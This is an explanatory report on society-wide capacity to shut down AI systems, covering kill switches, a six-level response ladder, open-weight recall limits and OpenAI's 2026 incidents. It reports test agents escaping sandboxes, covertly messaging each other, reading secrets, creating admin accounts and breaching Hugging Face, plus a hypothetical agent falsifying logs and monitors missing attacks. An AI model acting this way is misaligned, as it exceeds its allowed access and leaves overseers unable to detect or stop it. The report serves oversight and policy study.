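# Society-scale capacity to shut down AI systems in an emergency

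## What it would mean to shut down AI across a society

Shutdown capacity is the technical means, legal authority and practical readiness to halt AI systems quickly and cope with the consequences. Refineries and chemical plants already have dedicated safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. In 2026, American legislators and technology executives began calling for something comparable for AI, usually under the name "kill switch". They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that take actions through tools, accounts and networks as well as producing text) escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, uses the term for any mechanism that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing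 to an ongoing harmful event. Such mechanisms range from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a data center.

Most of this discussion concerns one kind of emergency, loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, uses the RAND Corporation's definition of loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The paper distinguishes this from misuse by a person and from ordinary breakdown, because in those cases the authorities can order the system's owner to act.

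### The parts of an AI service

An AI service, which customers see as a website or a feature inside another program, runs on a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The chips load the weights and compute an answer to each request, a step called inference, which takes far less computing power than training the model did. A data center supplies the chips with electricity, cooling and a network connection. Customers reach the model through accounts, using credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program use a system. Many of these customers are companies that have built the model into their own products. An agent adds a program that sends the model request after request and carries out what the output calls for, often with further credentials for email, code or payment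 systems.

People can intervene at any of these parts, and "off" means something different at each. The smallest stop cuts a single task off from the model. A working example is *Control Room*, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code gets an identifying number from Control Room. The code sends that number with each request to the inference engine, which runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room before it answers. If a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped and the engine denies the next request. The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model.

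The stop takes up to 35 seconds because OpenAI uses a cache to handle the volume of requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room itself goes down, the engines deny every request. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own and starts at the decision to stop, so it excludes the time it takes to notice a problem. The mechanism also doesn't stop anything an agent has already started on other people's machines.

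Other tools can stop AI at several scales. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. A shutdown can also apply to only some customers. In 2026, according to Lawfare, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and later reversed the order. Limiting who may use a model, slowing it down and removing its tools are graded measures, meaning emergency steps short of full shutdown.

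Restricting a model does not necessarily leave its chips idle. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allotted to that class of models fell by 59.2% while those allotted to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

A shutdown can also be legal, with a whole class of systems banned while the hardware keeps running. *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk from late 2023, proposed a national registry of advanced models and a law against selling, buying or giving away unregistered ones. Removing a model from the registry would shut it out of the market, and buyers would do much of the enforcement, as employers do when they check work permits. This would affect investment and ordinary commerce, but it would do little in the first hours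 of an emergency and would not physically stop anyone who ignored the law.

### Where the copies are

How hard a shutdown is depends mostly on who controls the hardware running the model and whether anyone knows where that hardware is.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is technically easy to shut down. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough, and that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". OpenAI's public service nearly fits this case. Raj notes that it is more centralised than the company's research computing and that OpenAI can already take model deployments down. But Vermeer doubts that companies would be willing to use such a switch, because a shutdown would cost them money and put them at a disadvantage to competitors.

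Colgan and colleagues built their main scenario around a copy running on identifiable hardware that the developer does not control. In this hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, where many companies rent space for servers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing relationship, extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees, and feeds the firm falsified logs. They chose this case because the agent is dangerous enough to need stopping but not so dangerous that officials would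 disregard legal obstacles.

A shutdown would also have to reach copies in unknown places. The developer may have released the system as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a thief may have taken the weights, or an agent may have moved to new machines. Running a system takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have trained it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, who points out that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and that somebody would have to find all of it first. Vermeer called a worldwide cutoff "an almost impossible thing to do". Colgan and colleagues exclude the hardest case from their analysis, in which an agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can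 detect it and issue an order. They write that a shutdown is unlikely to work in that case, and that some agents already seem able to move to almost any device.

### The ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible actions in six levels for cases where a shutdown could still work. Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and the costliest.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
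|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company deploying the system | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and revoked credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Model shutdown | Developer | Copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control |
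| 4 | Facility shutdown | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers (firms that carry traffic between networks), internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
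| 6 | Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The example of the invented cyber firm shows how the response escalates when earlier measures fail. Falsified logs defeat the monitoring. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because nobody has a complete list of them, and the developer has no control over the copy doing the damage. The next person with any power over the machine is the building's operator. From that level up, a shutdown can affect a whole site as well as the program, and in a colocation center an indiscriminate cutoff would stop other tenants' work too. The last resort is cutting grid power, which according to the paper is at best a weak backstop in the United States today.

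There is some evidence that the lower rungs are weak. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and say that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. Anthropic's own tests of its monitors, which Scribner summarises, used 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The monitors missed half of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results are weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but they do show that the bottom rung can fail.

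Developers may fail to stop a system because they are unwilling, because they are unable, because the system has turned their own credentials and monitoring against them, or because nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues' more worrying claim is that all four failures together are less unlikely than one might expect, because a capable system could cause them deliberately. It could deceive or coerce the people who would give the shutdown order, or tamper with the computers that would carry it out. This is an argument about what an adversarial system would try to do, and the test evidence they cite covers only the first two rungs.

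The order of the rungs is looser than the table suggests because, as Feldgoise and colleagues observe, every level has narrow and broad versions. Disconnecting one chip, an infrastructure measure, may disrupt far fewer people than revoking a large company's credentials. Feldgoise and colleagues also match the measure to the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the provider can block the account or its internet address. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broad measures at once and much more coordination. Whoever gives the order therefore has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

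### Emergency shutdown and a halt to development

An emergency shutdown targets AI systems that are already running, while a lasting halt to AI development mostly targets systems that nobody has built yet. People tend to call for both at around the same time. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches within days of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking the industry to slow down.

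*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats shutting down existing AI systems separately from halting the development of new ones. Its main subject is the halt, which one of the plans it reviews would keep in force for two decades. It distinguishes restrictions on training, on inference (running a model) and on post-training (adjusting a model after its main training run). If a dangerous system already exists, limits on training come too late and governments have to restrict inference. The paper's proposed moratorium on making new AI chips might, by its estimate, delay dangerous systems by decades, but on its own it would leave every existing model running. A shutdown takes away services people already use, while a halt mostly denies them future improvements, so someone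 could reasonably support either without the other.

The two share some groundwork. One plan in the paper, for a world that reacts only after serious harm, starts with an emergency response and follows it with global monitoring of computing power. Both require governments to know where the chips are. Barnett and colleagues judged in July 2025 that tracking shipments through manufacturers faced no technical hurdle, but that chips able to report their own location did not yet exist even as working prototypes. They conclude that governments must build these capabilities before they need them, and that tracking will get harder the longer they wait.

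### The trouble with the "kill switch"

People who want shutdown capacity kept ready argue that nobody can improvise a way to stop a system once it is out of control. They regard the incidents of 2026 as "warning shots", a phrase used by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. Critics say the term "kill switch" is misleading because it suggests one device and one decision, while a real shutdown would require many owners to take many actions and could itself do serious harm.

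Some of this criticism is about the term "kill switch". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is "reductive" to treat such a web of interconnected technologies as a single switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to describe an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks they will fail unless companies set their policies in advance. A related difficulty is deciding who would act when a model is built into someone else's software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* leaves open whether that is the vendor or the customer's head of IT.

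In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot writes that large organisations run thousands of models and agents, so shutting everything down to stop one of them would do more damage than the incident. He adds that the 2026 incidents were failures of configuration and monitoring, which no shutdown power would have prevented. That seems right, but an emergency stop is meant to limit the damage after prevention has failed. He proposes knowing which credentials and network paths an agent can reach and revoking them selectively. This is close to the second rung of the Brown ladder, so much of the disagreement is about whether to call such measures a kill switch.

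Better vocabulary would not answer the objection that a shutdown mechanism is itself a hazard. Lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) argue that compulsory switches would not fix the problem their proponents fear and would create new risks to infrastructure that the American economy depends on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that when a model disappears overnight, every workflow that relied on it stops, and that a switch officials use too readily or without clear standards could cause economic harm. The amount of harm depends largely on whether users have an older model, ordinary software or a manual procedure that can take over.

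## How developers halted their own AI systems in 2026

The best-documented AI shutdown of 2026 should have been the easiest kind, because the developer owned the models and controlled the computers they ran on. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own a week after the break-in ended and was still finding copies of the model to switch off nine days after that.

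### Warnings before the breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without internet access and with the usual safeguards switched off, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Some of the tasks may have no known solution, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They also found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, so an agent in one test run could continue work that an agent in another had begun. Stopping a single run would have achieved little, because its discoveries stayed on that service for the next agent to find.

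In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three occasions before the breach when staff saw part of what was happening. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement service.

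That last response interrupted the tests for about two days. It also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, because the leaders handling the incident did not know what the board was for. The tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The June 27 decision is the most telling, because the monitor worked and staff correctly identified the test responsible but let it run.

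### Whose agents were they?

Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

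OpenAI made the connection on July 20, while investigating a seemingly separate problem on its own network. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. By the time they told Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Until then, Hugging Face could defend its servers but had no way to stop the agents at their source. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know it needed to.

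### Ten days of stopping

The alert that led to this discovery came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool, and created an administrator account that responders deleted about eight hours after it was created. OpenAI then widened the halt in steps.

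| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| July 19 | ExploitGym runs already under way |
| July 20 | All new launches of ExploitGym, and at first all outbound network access for the research sandboxes where agents run code |
| By July 23 | All known work using the family of models behind the breach; OpenAI also locked down the weights |
| July 25 | All training and inference for the main model involved and for models derived from it |
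| July 29 | One more checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from the same family, which had seen little use |

In the last row's case, OpenAI owned every copy and believed it had shut down the whole family, but it had missed one. This problem would be much worse in a larger shutdown.

Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Anyone who halts a model therefore also has to remove the accounts and credentials it created. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

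The halt included models that played no part in the breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused inference on its research clusters for its most capable models wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. The incident did not affect the availability of OpenAI's products, so customers did not need a fallback.

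### The 30-minute rule

By August OpenAI had a new procedure for deciding when to halt its AI systems. Automated monitors examine the models' internal activity, written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something concerning. The most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

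Under this rule, staff who are unsure must stop. On June 27 the default seems to have been to continue. The rule still depends on staff answering the page and following the rule, so OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when paged staff do not respond within a short time.

If each step takes the full time that OpenAI allows, about an hour can pass between detection and pause. That would be a large improvement on July 19, but on July 11 the agents needed only 26 minutes to go from extracting the first internal data from a Hugging Face server to sharing live credentials for the company's production systems.

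The main argument for automating the decision to shut down a system is the speed of such attacks. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In a September 2 letter, it told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). At that point, people still decided whether to shut a system down.

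The difficulty with automatic shutdown is false alarms. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's monitors can miss problems and can also flag legitimate activity. A mistaken stop on a research cluster ruins an experiment, but stopping a service that customers depend on could do much more damage. Automatic shutdown also relies on the monitors, some of which are AI models themselves.

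OpenAI tested an expanded version of its monitor against a simulation of the July incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company found that the monitor could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because OpenAI ran the test itself and, during its review of the incident, had deliberately improved the monitor's ability to catch the behaviour seen in July. A new incident in September gave a better test.

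### The partial halts that followed

Before that incident, OpenAI had slowed its research because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the breach, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the resulting pause in Astra's development on August 7 and suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

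On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at tasks and learns from the ones that earn a reward. Smaller training runs and tests were continuing by then, as were other research and work on customer-facing products, according to Fortune (2026). The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on August 26, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved its safety and alignment work first.

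OpenAI says the burden on its research is great. It estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" because the company paused everything after the breach and then took extra time on safety.

RAND's Michael Vermeer raised the concern that companies would be unwilling to use a switch that cost them money and helped their competitors. OpenAI did accept delay, but only after its agents had broken into another company, and it chose the scope and length of the pauses itself. Its closest rival, Anthropic, took a different public position, saying on August 14 that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).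 Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which raised the cost of releasing a model later than the other.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their safeguards. In July, eleven days had passed between the agents' regaining internet access and the alert that exposed them.

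OpenAI's September pause was broader than the one in August. According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Verge, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and inference with tools on its top models from September 20. OpenAI's statement about the restart, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, describes a somewhat narrower pause covering reinforcement learning and "internal inference". The word "internal" suggests that customers could keep using models already on sale.

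Before restarting work, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. It reported finding no remaining route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. Work restarted on October 1, after 11 days, with internet access barred.

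A pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that assess AI safety, had also found several vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a 15-minute alert depends on that monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

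### Permission to keep running

In the autumn OpenAI began to require a reason for starting or continuing work, as well as for stopping it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to make theirs as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

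OpenAI put part of this into practice in November with Control Room, the system that cuts a research job off from its model within 35 seconds. Raj reports that each research job that runs agents now needs an approved safety case. OpenAI placed the check on each job's permission in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change their own job code, while all jobs must pass through a small number of engines. This also avoids relying on the job to shut itself down, since an agent may have taken control of the job's code.

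Control Room largely gives responders the means to find and halt tests across the whole company, which OpenAI promised in its August report. How well it works is harder to judge, because, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out, OpenAI had released no independent test results and no figures on how often staff had used the system or how many stops had followed false alerts. Those figures would show whether the 30-minute rule leads people to stop work too often or still not often enough.

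By November, safety reviews were routinely causing delays. That month OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a required review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Graded measures

OpenAI fully suspended the model behind the breach, a step it took less often than any other response in 2026. Most of its other responses were graded measures, which differ mainly in who is affected and what they lose.

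The smallest kind of halt stops a single conversation without affecting other users' conversations. OpenAI's monitors can do this for software developers who use its models, by identifying later requests as part of a flagged conversation and blocking them. This works only when requests are made in a way that lets the system link them. OpenAI still monitors other requests, but whether it can block what follows depends on how the developer has set up the software.

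A developer can also take away a model's tools and leave the model running. OpenAI did this in the days after the breach, and it now trains its leading models without live internet access. An agent that cannot run code or reach a network can still produce text, so researchers can keep studying it with less immediate danger. But much of an agent's value comes from its tools. For a company that uses an agent to handle its email or payments, losing those tools would be little different from losing the agent.

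Slowing down preserves more of the work than a full halt. In August OpenAI delayed its largest run but kept smaller ones going, and used them to gather evidence about whether the larger run would be safe. This approach suits a danger that grows with further training, but it would not help against an agent already operating on someone else's computers.

Developers can also limit who may use a model. In September OpenAI released Astra first to a small group that included the US government and companies in its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and planned to widen access once it was satisfied with the results. In July it had paused access to a long-running model that a limited number of its employees were using, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company used those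 failures to design new tests.

In both cases OpenAI restricted its own model. The US government, by contrast, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' existing access to its two most capable models. The employees who lost the long-running model could presumably go back to another one. A foreign business that had built its product on Anthropic's models faced a harder adjustment and had no say in the timing. The bills that followed in Congress address who should have the power to give such an order.

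Falling back to an earlier model is the measure that could make the others bearable for customers, but OpenAI's halts barely tested it because they affected research and models that the public did not yet have. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, customers kept using the models they already had. The nearest thing to a fallback was among OpenAI's researchers, where the shift of chips from Astra-class models to other classes in August suggests that some of the work moved to other models. Researchers can often switch models within days, but a hospital or bank that loses a model overnight needs a replacement it has already tested and staff who know how to switch to it.

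## Why released AI models cannot be recalled

Every halt OpenAI ordered in 2026 depended on the models running on computers that OpenAI controlled. Control Room can cut a research job off from its model because the check runs in OpenAI's own inference engine. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it releases the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model in their own inference engine, often free software, without an internet connection. The file holds numbers, and nothing in it contacts the developer, checks for permission or receives a stop order.

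Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot stop other people's copies by switching off a server or revoking an account. Nobody keeps a register of copies. A hosting site can count downloads, but it can't tell who kept the file, passed it on or deleted it. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models at more than 10 billion. That total surely includes many repeat and automated downloads, so it gives little idea of how many working copies exist.

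Users also retrain the models and publish the new versions. By March 2026, according to Xinhua, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. Software can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but a retrained variant contains different numbers, so its fingerprint is different.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Copies of the model keep any training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

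### Two attempts at withdrawal

Meta tried to get its LLaMA language models back after they leaked in 2023. On February 24 of that year, it had offered the models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, to researchers who applied for access. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Users quickly uploaded the models to the code-sharing site GitHub and to Hugging Face. Meta responded with takedown requests, and Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights.

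On March 20, 17 days after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that it believed was hosting its material or helping people download it (Meta, 2023). Other users had copied the project, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice covered only GitHub, which had no power over torrents, and CyberScoop had reported soon after the leak that the model was easy to download through various torrents. In June, two US senators complained to Meta that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

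The second attempt concerned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel's study *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* detected many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had partly used to train the Stable Diffusion models. The dataset's maintainers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models already trained on the original. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

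Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face that same week. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) reported that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The removal took down Runway's own page, but IEEE Spectrum had named Civitai as another host of the model, and Runway could not delete the copies on users' own machines. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, one Hugging Face user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, advised people to use another in its place.

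Neither case shows what a government could do with emergency powers and a full police effort. But Meta owned the file, had a copyright claim, and had the cooperation of the American websites it approached. It still had no list of the people who held the weights, and a government would not have one either.

### A terabyte in fourteen minutes

Open-weight models have since grown far larger than LLaMA. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Mistral followed in October with Large 4, which has about 1 trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for software development and agent work (Amazon, 2026). Shivam (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter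 model* that Ergo's licence lets people run, modify and redistribute it if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. Amazon could sue someone who broke that policy, but it couldn't stop their copy from running.

Large model files can be copied quickly. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data center, carries 10 billion bits per second, so the transfer takes a little over 13 minutes, or roughly 14 with network overhead. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours.

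Amazon offers Ergo in three versions that differ in how precisely they store each parameter. The file sizes below come from eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* (2026), and the GPU requirements come from Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* (2026). GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing. The copying times leave out overhead.

| Version of Ergo | File size | Copying time at 10 gigabits per second | Minimum hardware |
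|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 626 GB | About 8 minutes | Four Nvidia GB300 GPUs |
| 8-bit | 1.17 TB | About 16 minutes | Eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs |
| 16-bit | 2.22 TB | About 30 minutes | Sixteen GPUs |

Legal orders take far longer than copying a model. In the 17 days between the LLaMA leak and Meta's notice to GitHub, a single 10-gigabit line could have made about 1,750 copies of a one-terabyte model, one after another. Even if a court issued an order within a day, that line could have made about 100. Copies would multiply faster if recipients also shared the file. If everyone who had it passed on one copy per round at the same speed, ten rounds would take 2 hours and 20 minutes and leave more than 1,000 copies. Few people have the connection or the disks for that, so real copies would spread more slowly.

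Besides being slow, legal orders require a known recipient. A court can serve an order on the operator of a known data center, but not on the holders of a released model if nobody can name them. Even if an order reached all but one holder, the remaining one would still have a complete model and could begin copying it again.

### How far open models trail

The most capable models have so far been closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. The time open models take to catch up therefore indicates how long a society has between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its release in a model that nobody can recall.

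Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. Using this index, it found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of about three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

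AISI measured the cyber gap differently. It tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated company networks, one of which involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and got about as far in the simulated networks as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that open models are catching up in this field. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it used fewer of those tests.

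The real gap may be larger than these averages. In Amazon's comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public software benchmark. But Opus 5.5 won by 85.3 to 58.6 on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of training data. The second result is weaker evidence than an independent test would be, because Amazon designed the test and, as a major investor in Anthropic, had some reason to present Anthropic's models favourably. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

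A model can still cause harm without being the best. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The developer of a closed model could respond by blocking the accounts involved or withdrawing the model, but Z.ai cannot do either for copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines.

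### The protection from rare hardware

Weights are useless without chips to run them, and the largest models need many. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) for serving Kimi K3 to customers. Notebookcheck suggests an Nvidia DGX B200 server, with 1,440 GB of GPU memory, just to load the model. Even that looks slightly too small, because the download is 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026). Few private individuals own such a machine, so a government that knew where the large servers were would know most of the places where K3 could run.

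This protection is already weaker for Ergo. Its 4-bit version would take up less than half of that server's GPU memory, so four GPUs could hold it. A mid-sized company or a university can afford four GPUs, and anyone without them can rent them.

Smaller models are even easier to copy and run. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the index in February 2026. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model when it came out in May 2025, scored 143.4. The margins of error overlap so much that the two scores are best treated as equal. At one byte per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can copy in 28 seconds. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 17.5 GB, small enough for a high-end gaming graphics card.

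That nine-month interval fits Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer GPUs match the best models within a year. The rarity of more powerful hardware thus seems to delay wide access to any given level of capability by about a year. The estimate comes from benchmarks, and small models may do worse at long, unfamiliar tasks than their scores imply, so the real delay could be longer. Even a year would give companies time to fix vulnerable software and governments time to prepare.

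### What each lever reaches

Hosting sites are the quickest place to act. If Hugging Face removed a model, casual users would stop finding it and new downloads would fall. But the removal wouldn't delete existing copies, and sites in other countries might keep theirs. Xinhua reports that the Chinese platform AtomGit has more than 11 million registered users, and an American order would have little effect there.

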